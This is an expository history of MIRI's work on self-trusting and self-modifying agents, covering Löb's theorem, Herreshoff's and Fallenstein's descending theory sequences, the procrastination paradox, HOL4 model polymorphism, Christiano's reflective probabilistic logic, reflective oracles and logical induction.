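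Weaver proved that no consistent system can pass the for-all test completely. Let A(n) be the sentence "n is not the code of a proof of ⊥ in T". T can prove that A(n) is provable for every n. If n does not encode such a proof, a mechanical check confirms this. If n does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). If T passed the test, it could drop "is provable" and conclude that A(n) holds for every n. This would mean that T proves its own consistency, which it cannot do. A repair can therefore pass only for some statements, or only for proofs in a system other than its own.

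A reasoner can also trust other reasoners too much. In Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a mathematician claims to have proved a theorem because the mathematician's thesis adviser proved it. The adviser's proof relied on an earlier adviser in the same way, and so on without end. Nobody in the chain has proved the theorem without relying on someone else's proof. Löb's theorem prevents this in a system like PA, because each adviser would need a weaker system than the student, and such a chain must end.

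### Repairs that prove too much

One possible repair changes the agent's rule for acting and leaves the formal system alone, but it would make the agent accept any action. Under this rule, the agent may take an action if the action is safe, or if T proves that the action meets this same criterion. Let C be the sentence "this action meets the criterion". T then proves C ↔ (Safe or □C), which implies □C → C. By Löb's theorem, T proves C for every action.

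Another idea is an endless sequence of systems in which each assumes the soundness of the next but not its own. Let Sₙ be PA together with the sentence □ₙ₊₁φ → φ for every φ, where □ₙ₊₁φ means that Sₙ₊₁ proves φ. An agent that reasons in S₀ could build one that reasons in S₁, which could build one that reasons in S₂, and so on. Exactly one sequence fits this definition, although it looks circular because each system refers to the next and there is no last one. Stiennon wrote up the proof, by Will Sawin and Fallenstein, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

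Every system in the sequence is inconsistent. Informally, adding 1 to every index turns a proof in S₀ into a proof in S₁, so by trusting S₁, S₀ in effect trusts itself. Löb's theorem gives a more exact argument. Let I be the sentence "every system in the sequence is inconsistent".

1. Suppose PA proves I.
2. Each Sₙ contains PA, so Sₙ also proves I. In particular, it proves that Sₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
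3. But Sₙ has the axiom □ₙ₊₁⊥ → ⊥, which means that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent. So Sₙ is inconsistent.
4. This holds for every n, so I is true.
5. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, so it proves □I → I. By Löb's theorem, PA proves I.
6. S₀ therefore proves that S₁ is inconsistent, which contradicts its own axiom.

### Herreshoff's descending sequence

Herreshoff repaired the sequence by attaching a condition to each axiom. Let Z(n) be the sentence "n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is standard set theory without the axiom of choice. The axioms of Sₙ are now those of PA together with

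Z(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ)

for every φ, including formulas with a variable. If ZF is consistent, as almost all mathematicians believe, Z(n) is true for every n. Sₙ can confirm its own condition by checking the single number n, and from then on it trusts Sₙ₊₁ completely. What PA cannot prove is that Z(n) holds for all n, because that would amount to proving ZF consistent. The argument against the simpler sequence therefore breaks down at step 4, which needs Z(n) for every n at once.

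To show that S₀ is consistent, the draft uses a stronger system, here called R, which extends PA with a definition of truth for sentences of arithmetic. R is still much weaker than ZF. The argument in R is as follows.

1. Suppose S₀ proves a contradiction. Some line of that proof is the first false one.
2. The axioms of PA are true, and the rules of inference lead from truths to truths. So the first false line must be one of the new axioms, Z(0) → (□₁φ → φ).
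3. A conditional is false only if its first half is true and its second half is false. So Z(0) is true, S₁ proves φ, and φ is false.
4. S₁ has now proved a false sentence, and the same reasoning applies to its proof. So Z(1) is true and S₂ proves something false, and so on.
5. Therefore Z(n) is true for every n, which means that ZF is consistent.

R thus proves that if S₀ is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent. If S₀ really were inconsistent, R would also prove that inconsistency, since a proof of a contradiction can be checked mechanically, and R would therefore prove that ZF is consistent. ZF proves everything that R proves about arithmetic, so ZF would then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF cannot do this if it is consistent, so if ZF is consistent, S₀ is too.

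The drawback is that every Sₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent. The proof adds to each Sₙ the assumption that ZF is consistent. Each enlarged system then proves that the next one is consistent, because otherwise Sₙ₊₁ would refute the assumption, and since Sₙ trusts Sₙ₊₁, this would contradict the assumption added to Sₙ. By the argument against the simpler sequence, all the enlarged systems are inconsistent, so each Sₙ refutes the assumption. S₀ therefore proves that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF, although for each particular number, it proves that this number does not.

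This false belief could affect what an agent does. Under the earlier rule, an agent may run only programs it can prove will finish. An agent reasoning in S₀ would approve a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF until it finds one, and the program would run forever.

Herreshoff's sequence passes the tiling test because the chain of successors has no end and no system in it is weaker than PA plus trust in PA. The draft also claimed that the sequence passes the for-all test. Sₙ can infer "for every x, φ(x)" from "for every x, Sₙ₊₁ proves φ(x)", but by Weaver's argument it cannot always make the same inference from its own proofs. Reflective and naturalistic trust are limited in the same way. An agent that reasons in S₅ can accept a theorem from a successor that reasons in S₆, but not from a twin that reasons in S₅.

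### The procrastination paradox

Even Herreshoff's sequence turned out to provide too much trust. Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent whose only goal is to press a button eventually. At each step it can press the button or wait. The agent reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. It concludes that waiting will still meet its goal, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every step, so it never presses the button.

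Demski reports that agents based on Herreshoff's sequence fall into this trap. They can do so without contradicting themselves because S₀ proves the false theorem that some number N encodes a contradiction in ZF. If such an N existed, Z(N) would be false, and the agent that reasons in S_N could not trust a successor and would have to press the button itself. In reality there is no such N, and each agent hands the task to the next one forever.

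An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory does press the button, because it cannot prove that its successor will. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way standard set theory solves the procrastination paradox. They add that the agent's faulty argument needs only enough trust in a successor's reasoning, not formal proofs. A probabilistic system that MIRI had designed to avoid the obstacle has the same flaw.

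One approach is to limit how far each system trusts the next. Christiano and Fallenstein worked out an alternative to Herreshoff's sequence at MIRI's December 2013 workshop, and Fallenstein wrote it up in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*. All the systems in the new sequence are sound, so none proves anything false about ZF. Each trusts the next only for claims of the form "every number passes this mechanical test". A safety goal such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world" has this form if a computer can simulate the environment. The goal of pressing the button at some time does not, because it is a claim that a suitable time exists, so this limited trust gives the agent no reason to wait.

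A computer cannot generate an infinite chain of sufficiently strong systems that are all sound and that each trust the next completely, meaning that each has the full soundness schema for the next. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) starts from a known theorem that implies this limit. By that theorem, no algorithm can list an infinite sequence of sufficiently strong systems that are all 2-consistent and each prove the next 2-consistent. 2-consistency is stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness, so every sound system is 2-consistent, and a system with the full soundness schema for the next can prove the next 2-consistent. Herreshoff's chain is possible because its systems are not all sound, and Fallenstein's because its systems do not trust their successors completely.

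Fallenstein and Soares applied the sound sequence to a more detailed agent, which has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests better ones. The agent does not need to trust this component, because each suggestion must come with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's, and a simple program checks the proof. If the agent wants to replace itself with another agent of this kind, it runs into the Löbian obstacle. The sound sequence allows unlimited rewrites, but only if the claim that one action is at least as good as another has the right form.

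Suppose each action a yields a utility U(a, t) between 0 and 1 at each future step t, and later steps receive weights γ(t) that add up to a finite total. The agent wants to show that the weighted utilities of a add up to at least as much as those of the fallback f. Both sums are infinite, so no finite calculation settles the matter directly. But the claim is equivalent to the following inequality for all whole numbers m and k:

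γ(0)U(a, 0) + … + γ(m)U(a, m) + [all the weights after step m] ≥ γ(0)U(f, 0) + … + γ(k)U(f, k)

The left side assumes that a yields the maximum utility of 1 after step m, and the right side ignores everything that f yields after step k. Both assumptions favour a, so a is worse than f if the inequality fails for some m and k, and at least as good if it holds for all m and k. If a computer can calculate the utilities, the weights and their total, it can check the inequality for each m and k in finitely many steps, so the claim has the required form.

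The same analysis exposed a further problem for Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which must prove that a rewrite is better than carrying on unchanged. The machine cannot prove that its own formal system is consistent. If the system is inconsistent, it can prove anything, so a later version might accept a "proof" that happens to recommend the best possible policy. Because the machine cannot rule this out, it cannot prove that any rewrite is better than carrying on.

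### Fallenstein's unknown number

The draft's other construction, due to Fallenstein, lets every successor use the same formal system. The draft calls it parametric polymorphism, and later work calls it model polymorphism. It adds to PA a symbol κ (the Greek letter kappa) for a whole number about which the system has no other information. Call the resulting system K. Its new axioms are

κ > 0 → (□φ → φ[κ−1])

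for every φ, where □ means provability in K itself and φ[κ−1] is φ with κ − 1 written in place of κ. In words, if κ is positive and K proves φ, then φ is true of the number one below κ.

K is consistent because all its axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. The proof is by induction. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so the new axioms hold trivially. Now suppose all the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything K proves is also true when κ is n. So if K proves φ, then φ[κ−1] is true when κ is n + 1, because κ − 1 is then n. The new axioms therefore also hold when κ is n + 1, and by induction they hold for every number.

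Löb's theorem still applies to K but causes no problem. For a sentence φ that does not mention κ, K proves only that if κ > 0, then □φ → φ. To prove the soundness schema itself, K would have to prove κ > 0, which it cannot do because everything it proves is true when κ is 0.

In one example, an agent acts once per step and must never cause harm. It may take an action only if K proves that the action is safe for κ steps, meaning that no harm occurs at this step or the next κ − 1. If it finds no such proof, it shuts down harmlessly. The agent wants to perform a harmless action now and then keep running under the same rule. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. If κ is positive, the agent knows that K will prove its next action safe for κ steps, and the new axiom lets it conclude that the action will be safe for κ − 1 steps. Adding the present harmless step gives the κ safe steps it had to prove,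 and the agent doesn't need to predict what it will do next.

If κ is 3, the reasoning works out like this:

| Time of action | Steps that the agent proves safe | Steps for which its predecessor relies on that proof |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1, 2, 3 | none (no predecessor) |
| Step 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Step 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4 |
| Step 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5 |

The agent at step 1 can trust the sequence only through step 3. But the agent at step 2 uses the same system and rule, without starting from a smaller κ, and its own proof reaches step 4. An outside observer can go further because the step 1 agent's proof is valid for every value of κ. Setting κ = 1,000 shows that the first 1,000 steps are safe, and larger values cover any later step.

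The agent cannot draw this conclusion itself. It has to reason as if its future ended after some unknown finite number of steps, κ, and state its goals in terms of κ. It is unclear what κ would mean to a real agent, or what it would mean for the agent to believe K. The agent cannot exploit the limit, however, because its proof has to work for every value of κ. A plan that leads to disaster at step 1,000 therefore fails the test.

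This also explains why K avoids the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent's goal is to press the button within κ + 1 steps. It may wait only if it can prove in K that it will still meet this deadline. Such a proof would have to hold for κ = 0, where the agent misses the deadline if it waits.

K passes the tiling test with no loss of strength. On the for-all test, if φ does not mention κ, K can get from "for every n, φ(n) is provable" to "for every n, φ(n)" only under the condition that κ is positive. It has reflective and naturalistic trust under the same condition. If φ mentions κ, as the safety claims do, a proof by another agent loses one step. Other variations followed. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* lists a May 2014 version with infinite values of κ and a 2015 draft that uses paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every statement.

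### Weaver's weaker kind of trust

Weaver wanted to let agents act on the knowledge that a proof exists without having to believe what it proves. The simplest way is to change the rule for acting so that □A permits any action that A permits. This handles the assistant and the notebook. But an agent might prove "A or □A" without proving either one. The rule then doesn't let it act, even though either one would permit the action.

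Deleting every □ before deciding would be dangerous. PA proves Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent. Without the references to provability, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", so an agent that followed the deletion rule would treat PA as inconsistent.

Weaver's solution uses a new predicate, "assertible", for sentences that have a perfect rational justification, which may go beyond proof in any particular formal system. Whatever holds is assertible. If A(n) is assertible for every n, so is "for every n, A(n)". If "A or B" is assertible, then A is assertible or B is. But Weaver includes no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible", because such a rule would cover every justification, including those that rely on the rule itself. For sentences about assertibility, Weaver also drops the assumption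 that "A or not A" always holds.

These restrictions keep paradoxes out. Take a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". Whatever holds is assertible, so if L holds, it is assertible. But L also implies that it is not assertible, so L is false. If we could also infer L from "L is assertible", then L could not be assertible, because L is false. But "L is not assertible" is equivalent to L, so we would have a contradiction. Without that inference, the argument ends with "L is false".

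A system with this predicate can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver adds an axiom stating that each of the system's main axioms is assertible. The added axiom is assertible too, because it holds. Each inference preserves assertibility, so by induction every line of every proof is assertible. The system can also prove that its own consistency is assertible, without proving that it is consistent. Weaver showed that if the original arithmetic is sound, the extended system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic. It also never proves that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on.

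An agent then needs only one extra rule: whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" also permits it. If the assistant reports a proof of A, the agent concludes that A is assertible and may act. If the agent proves "A or □A", it can conclude that A is assertible in either case. If it proves that A(n) is provable for every n, it can conclude that "for every n, A(n)" is assertible. So Weaver's agents act as the tests of for-all belief, reflective trust and naturalistic trust require, but they do not acquire the corresponding beliefs.

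Indefinite tiling is harder, because an agent that delegates must approve every decision its successor might make. Weaver's safest suggestion is to let the successor prove theorems but not act on them, which reduces the problem to that of the assistant. For successors that do act, Weaver resorts to an infinite sequence of unknown numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each 1 larger than the next. The first agent may act if it can prove that its action makes success assertible at κ₁ levels ("it is assertible that it is assertible that …"), while its successor needs only κ₂ levels. The first agent's reasoning about its successor adds one level, which meets the first agent's requirement because κ₂ + 1 = κ₁.

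No ordinary whole numbers can keep falling by 1 forever. The axioms are still consistent, because any contradiction would use only finitely many of them, and ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of them. Weaver suggested thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified, very large number. He found Herreshoff's and Fallenstein's constructions clever but artificial, conceded that this one was artificial too, and thought the problem as posed probably had no natural solution. Demski confirms that the extra rule alone does not remove the Löbian obstacle. An agent can see that its successor must have a proof of safety with some number of levels, but cannot tell how many.

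### Putting κ into a proof assistant

By January 2015, the subject was called Vingean reflection and was part of MIRI's plans. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists it as one of four topics in the design of highly reliable agents, along with realistic world-models, decision theory and logical uncertainty. Fallenstein and Soares reviewed the work on it in a separate report. According to MIRI's published summary, they doubted that real agents would act entirely on formal proofs. But they argued that the usual model of rational choice, maximising expected utility, violates the Vingean principle, and that proofs were the best formal model then available of abstract reasoning about a successor.

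Fallenstein also worked with Ramana Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, to see how well one of the constructions would work in real software. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein's reason was that researchers who study only the theory may misjudge where the engineering difficulties lie. Fallenstein and Kumar chose HOL4, a proof assistant, or program that helps people write formal proofs and checks every step. HOL4 uses a formal system called higher-order logic, which the letters HOL stand for.

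Kumar and others had already described HOL inside HOL and shown there that whatever this inner copy proves is true in every mathematical model of it. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, connected the inner copy to HOL itself. Their program takes a statement, builds a model in which the inner version of the statement means the same as the original, and proves that it does. So if the inner copy proves the statement, the statement is true in the model and therefore true outside it. The program takes about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proofs.

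By Gödel's theorem, this cannot work without an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets by taking unions or forming the set of all subsets. Set theorists often study this assumption, but HOL does not prove it. With this assumption, the outer system can trust the inner system's proofs only if they do not use the assumption themselves. To trust proofs that assume one inaccessible cardinal, the outer system must assume two, and in general it must assume n + 1 to trust proofs that assume n. The result is another ladder of increasingly strong assumptions.

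Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. The simplest safe rule is to demand a proof that the new version is safe and a check that its replacement mechanism has not changed. The designers then have to justify the mechanism only once. If new versions may also change the mechanism, the designers need an argument they can repeat at every replacement, and κ provides one. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. The system accepts v only with a proof of this statement:

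For every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

The outer system can conclude from the existence of such a proof that if there are t + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v). The original version is safe for t + 1 updates if it behaves safely itself and every version it accepts is safe for t. So if there are t + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals, the original is safe for t + 1 updates. New versions have to prove a statement of the same form, so they can use the same argument. The extra cardinal at each step makes up for the update that has just happened, much as κ − 1 future steps and one present step make κ.

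To conclude that the system is safe for any number of updates, one still has to assume that t nested inaccessible cardinals exist for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that this follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a stronger assumption that is not uncommon in set theory. This is a lot to assume in order to keep one file safe, but it allows the approval of future versions whose replacement mechanisms nobody has designed yet.

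The work revealed difficulties that the theory had not made obvious. According to MIRI, the most important was HOL's polymorphism, which lets one statement apply to many types of object at once. Fallenstein and Kumar let a type variable stand for the universe of sets in which they build their model. If the statement they want to transfer mentions that variable, the program requires a universe that is smaller than itself.

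The theorem prover Milawa already let users replace its entire proof checker if they proved that the new checker accepts only what the old one could already prove. The replacement can work faster, but it can't prove anything new, and this restriction avoids the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Kumar hoped their method would allow a replacement that proves more, given a proof that the additional theorems are true. They left such a self-modifying system for later, along with toy agents that reason inside HOL. The Future of Life Institute's *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* lists a recommended grant of $36,750 for Kumar's work on trust between self-modifying agents. Progress was slow because HOL had many small flaws.

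### What still seemed wrong in 2015

When the July 2015 workshop ended, MIRI had designs that avoided both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. Demski counts two: Fallenstein's κ and a modified version of Herreshoff's sequence. Hardly anyone was satisfied with them, but they solved all the standard example problems, so it was hard to say what they lacked. The participants therefore looked for harder examples.

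In one of these, an agent faces a decision that requires a lot of computation and sees that an exact copy of itself has already made it. The agent can prove that the copy acts only on proofs of safety, so it should be able to save time by taking the same action. None of the designs allows this. An agent that uses κ trusts its copies about future decisions but not about the present one, because their conclusions are always weakened by one step when the agent adopts them.

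A commenter on Demski's summary thought the agent was right to refuse. Suppose a reliable predictor tells the agent that it is about to take some action. If the agent trusts its own decisions, it will infer that the action is safe and take it, whatever the action is. The commenter wanted a guarantee that some version of the agent had checked each decision and not just passed the task along. Demski then revised the example so that the copy had made the decision on its own, or at least the chain of copying had a beginning. The request seems reasonable with this change, but the designs still cannot meet it.

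In another example, an agent examines its own code. If it must be certain of future safety but cannot prove that it will itself be safe, it will want to shut down or rewrite itself. Agents based on Herreshoff's sequence have to rewrite themselves every time they examine their code, because they trust only the next system in the sequence, not their own. An agent that uses κ can leave itself unchanged. Yudkowsky argued that the κ agent passes this test only on a technicality, because it trusts its later self only for having one fewer step left.

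All these agents also require certainty before they act, and the 2013 draft had already shown why this would be hard to relax. When one component suggests actions and another checks the proofs, a bad suggester can at worst withhold a good proof, in which case the agent does nothing. With probabilities, missing information can lead to a bad action. Suppose an agent accepts any bet worth at least $20 on average, and a bet on a fair coin pays $50 for heads and $10 for tails. The agent accepts, because the bet is worth $30 on average. But if the suggester has seen the coin land tails and does not report it, the agent accepts a bet worth only $10. The draft avoided this problem by requiring the agent to observe every uncertain quantity before acting, which excludes the decisions for which an agent needs probabilities.

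## 2013–2018: replacing proof with probability

Nearly every real decision is made under uncertainty. A driver who brakes on a wet road, for example, cannot prove that the car will stop in time. A MIRI researcher told Open Philanthropy that the systems they had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do, and that logic was a tool for studying those systems.

Researchers also had a more technical reason to try probabilities. Löb's theorem is about what a system can prove, whereas an agent that reasons with probabilities may need only an approximately accurate picture of itself. If it knows its own probabilities to within one in a billion, it will misjudge the value of a bet by at most about a billionth of the stake, which will rarely change its decision. Researchers hoped that tolerating such a small error would be enough to avoid the paradoxes of self-reference.

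### Knowing one's own probabilities to within any margin

Christiano brought a version of this idea to a week-long MIRI workshop with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász. They spent the week showing that one variant after another failed. A day after the workshop was supposed to end, they found one that seemed to work. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. A language that cannot define truth for its own sentences can still contain a symbol for the probabilities a reasoner assigns to them.

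*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* (Soares, 2013) goes through the construction step by step. The construction starts with a function P that gives every sentence a number between 0 and 1. P must be coherent, meaning that one can spread a total weight of 1 over all possible mathematical worlds so that P(φ) is the combined weight of the worlds in which φ is true. A coherent P gives every contradiction probability 0, and P(φ) always equals P(φ and ψ) plus P(φ and not ψ). P must also give probability 1 to the axioms of some chosen theory, such as ZFC.

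The language then gets a symbol for P, so that sentences can mention probabilities. P(φ) is the number that the function actually gives to φ, while P(⌜φ⌝) is the expression inside the language that is supposed to stand for this number. So far nothing makes the two agree. P might give φ probability 1 and at the same time be certain that P(⌜φ⌝) is below 1. The obvious remedy is to require, for all fractions a and b:

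a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

No coherent P meets this requirement. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 1. If P(G) is below 1, then P must assign probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜G⌝) < 1, and therefore to G, so P(G) is 1. If P(G) is 1, then P assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(⌜G⌝) < 1, so by the requirement P(G) is below 1.

Christiano and his co-authors therefore kept only one direction, which they called the reflection principle:

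If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1

P now assigns probability 1 to every true statement that places one of its probabilities strictly between two fractions, however close together they are, but it need not assign probability 1 to a true statement of the exact value. A version of the converse still follows. If P assigns any positive probability to a ≤ P(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b, then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b. Otherwise P(φ) would lie strictly outside that range, and P would assign probability 1 to the statement that it did.

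The sentence "You assign this statement a probability below 30 percent" corresponds to a formal sentence W that is equivalent to P(⌜W⌝) < 0.3.

- If P(W) were 0.29, P would be certain that P(⌜W⌝) is below 0.3. It would then be certain of W, and P(W) would be 1.
- If P(W) were 0.31, P would be certain that P(⌜W⌝) is above 0.3. It would then be certain that W is false, and P(W) would be 0.
- So P(W) must be exactly 0.3. P is certain that the value lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and in every narrower interval around 0.3, but not on which side of 0.3 it falls. It gives 30 percent to "slightly below" and 70 percent to "exactly 0.3 or slightly above".

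These probabilities are consistent because W is equivalent to the value being below 0.3. From outside P, we can see that the value is exactly 0.3, so W is false. P cannot establish this, because doing so would require infinitely precise information about its own probability.

Christiano and his co-authors used Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable P exists. For each coherent function P, they considered the set of all coherent functions that assign probability 1 to every true interval statement about P's values. The theorem implies that some function belongs to its own set, so it assigns probability 1 to the true interval statements about itself. They concluded that Tarski's result is in a sense "an artifact of the infinite precision demanded by reasoning about complete certainty".

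### What the result left out

Kakutani's theorem guarantees that P exists but gives no way to compute it. When Yudkowsky announced the draft, he wrote that it did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. Resolving it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

P also obeys the reflection principle but cannot be certain of the general statement that it does, because that certainty would lead to a contradiction. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a coherent P that satisfies the principle cannot even give a positive probability to the statement that it is coherent and satisfies an internal version of the principle. This ended an attempt to build a system that would gain self-knowledge by repeatedly updating on its own reflection principle, since a reasoner cannot update on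 something to which it gives probability zero. In the discussion below the post, researchers considered an internal principle that tolerates a fixed margin of error. It holds for each sentence separately, but Christiano seemed to have an argument, which nobody had written up, that P could not be certain of it for all sentences at once if the margin was small. An agent that wants to approve a successor needs a general statement of this kind, because it does not know which sentences the successor will come to believe.

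Gary Drescher pointed out a further problem that arises when an agent uses P to make decisions. Let G be equivalent to P(⌜G⌝) < 0.1, so that P(G) is 0.1. Option A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it is worth $9 on average. Option B always pays $5. Suppose the agent is already certain that it will choose B. Choosing A then has probability zero, and the reflection principle doesn't constrain what the agent believes would follow from an event of probability zero. The agent can therefore value A at less than $5 and choose B, just as it expected. Fallenstein had met similar problems and thought that applying the theory to decisions would need new ideas.

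### Löb's theorem with a margin of error

It was still unclear whether a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem might hold. In *Probabilistic Löb theorem*, Armstrong (2013) wrote □ₐQ for "P(⌜Q⌝) is at least 1 − a" and asked whether a system that can prove □ₐQ → Q must also be able to prove Q.

The usual proof relies on the third derivability condition, □φ → □□φ, which a system like Christiano's meets only approximately. If the probability of φ is at least 1 − a, the system can assign a probability near 1 to the statement that φ's probability is at least 1 − a − f, where f can be as small as we like but not zero. Armstrong took a sentence L that is equivalent to "if P(⌜L⌝) is at least 1 − b, then Q" and followed Löb's argument. He arrived at "if P(⌜L⌝) is at least 1 − d, then Q", where d is smaller than b by the amount f. This is weaker than L because it applies only when L's probability meets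 a slightly higher threshold. The proof stops there because the system cannot derive L, as it could if f were zero.

A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem also has a counterexample, as long as the system knows that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Let F be a contradiction. The system proves "not F", so it can show that P(⌜not F⌝) is above 0.99 and P(⌜F⌝) is therefore below 0.01. This refutes "P(⌜F⌝) is at least 0.5". Since a conditional with a false first half is true, the system proves "if P(⌜F⌝) is at least 0.5, then F". The theorem would then require the system to prove F, which it does not. The same argument does not work in PA, because PA would have to refute □⊥, which would mean proving its own consistency.

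Armstrong concluded that identical probabilistic systems could trust each other to within an arbitrarily small margin. Commenters on the post noted that small margins need not add up to a large one, even along an endless chain of agents. If one agent allows for an error of 1 percent, the next for half a percent, the next for a quarter, and so on, the total never exceeds 2 percent. This counterexample removes only one argument against self-trust and does not provide an agent that trusts itself.

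Logicians outside MIRI later worked on similar ideas. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers adding to a theory the principle that whatever the theory proves has probability 1. The principle resembles the soundness schema, but a statement with probability 1 need not be true, so the paper suggests that a reasonable theory could adopt the principle about itself without contradiction.

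### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) turned the idea into a tool for agents that reason about one another. In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A reflective oracle takes a probability p and a program that may use random numbers and consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the program outputs 1 with a probability above p, answers no if the probability is below p, and may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

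This freedom to answer at random serves the same purpose as the margin of error in Christiano's system. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with a probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random in that case.

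A reflective oracle lets an agent assign probabilities to the behaviour of equally complex agents that are also predicting it. In game theory, this leads to Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the approach to players who know neither the game nor their opponents' strategies. Its strategies come arbitrarily close to equilibrium and are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate them with guesses that eventually settle, but cannot determine when they have settled.

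Reflective oracles assume too much as a solution to the tiling problem. An agent with one can ask what its successor will do in any situation and check whether it approves. Its trust therefore depends on predicting the successor's actions, which the Vingean principle rules out. No real machine can predict the output of every computation, including its own.

Like Christiano's probabilistic logic, they fall into the procrastination paradox. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers an endless line of agents, each of which presses a button unless the oracle predicts with certainty that a later agent will press it. The prediction that someone from here on will press the button must then be certain at every point in the line. If it were less than certain for one agent, it would also be less than certain for the next, so the first of the two would press the button and make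 the prediction certain after all. Yet the oracle can consistently predict that each agent will wait and that someone will eventually press the button, because each prediction that someone will press depends only on the next one.

### A market in mathematical sentences

A usable theory would have to describe reasoners with limited time. Such reasoners have logical uncertainty, meaning they are unsure of facts that follow from what they already know. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this. A coherent probability assignment never gives a statement a lower probability than something that implies it, and every statement implies every mathematical truth. So if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would have to be certain of that digit without calculating it.

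In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues proposed a solution based on a stock market. Each sentence φ has a share that is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probabilities, which can change daily, are the prices at which it has to buy and sell these shares. If φ has probability 0.75 on day n, a share of φ costs 75 cents that day. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable source publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

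A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Strategies must also be continuous, so a very small change in price can cause only a small change in the number of shares traded.

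One judges a trader by valuing its holdings in every way that is compatible with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these valuations never drop below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. Suppose the market keeps the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the theorem has been published, the trader's possible loss stops growing and its profit rises by 50 cents a day. Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. If "φ or ψ" is a theorem but neither φ nor ψ has a proof, ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10.

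A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. This is a weaker version of an old argument for ordinary probability theory, which holds that a rational person's odds should not let anyone construct a set of bets that is sure to win. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that nobody can find such bets quickly.

They also give an algorithm that computes a logical inductor. The algorithm combines all the efficient traders, each with a limited budget, into a single trader that would exploit the market if any of them could. On day n, it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. The combined trader's total gain stays below $1, so neither it nor any of the individual traders exploits the market.

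Another fixed-point theorem, Brouwer's, guarantees that such prices exist. It applies to a rule that raises the price of every sentence the combined trader wants to buy and lowers the price of every sentence it wants to sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Since strategies are continuous, the rule must leave some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it cannot profit. The algorithm finds a close enough approximation by trying one set of prices after another.

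Continuity also solves the problem of the 30 percent sentence. For each day n, let Wₙ be equivalent to "the price of Wₙ on day n is below 30 cents". If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 30 cents, no price would be stable. With continuous strategies, there is a price in between at which they neither buy nor sell. As n grows, the price of Wₙ on day n converges to 30 cents, which is the same answer as in the 2013 result but is now produced by an algorithm.

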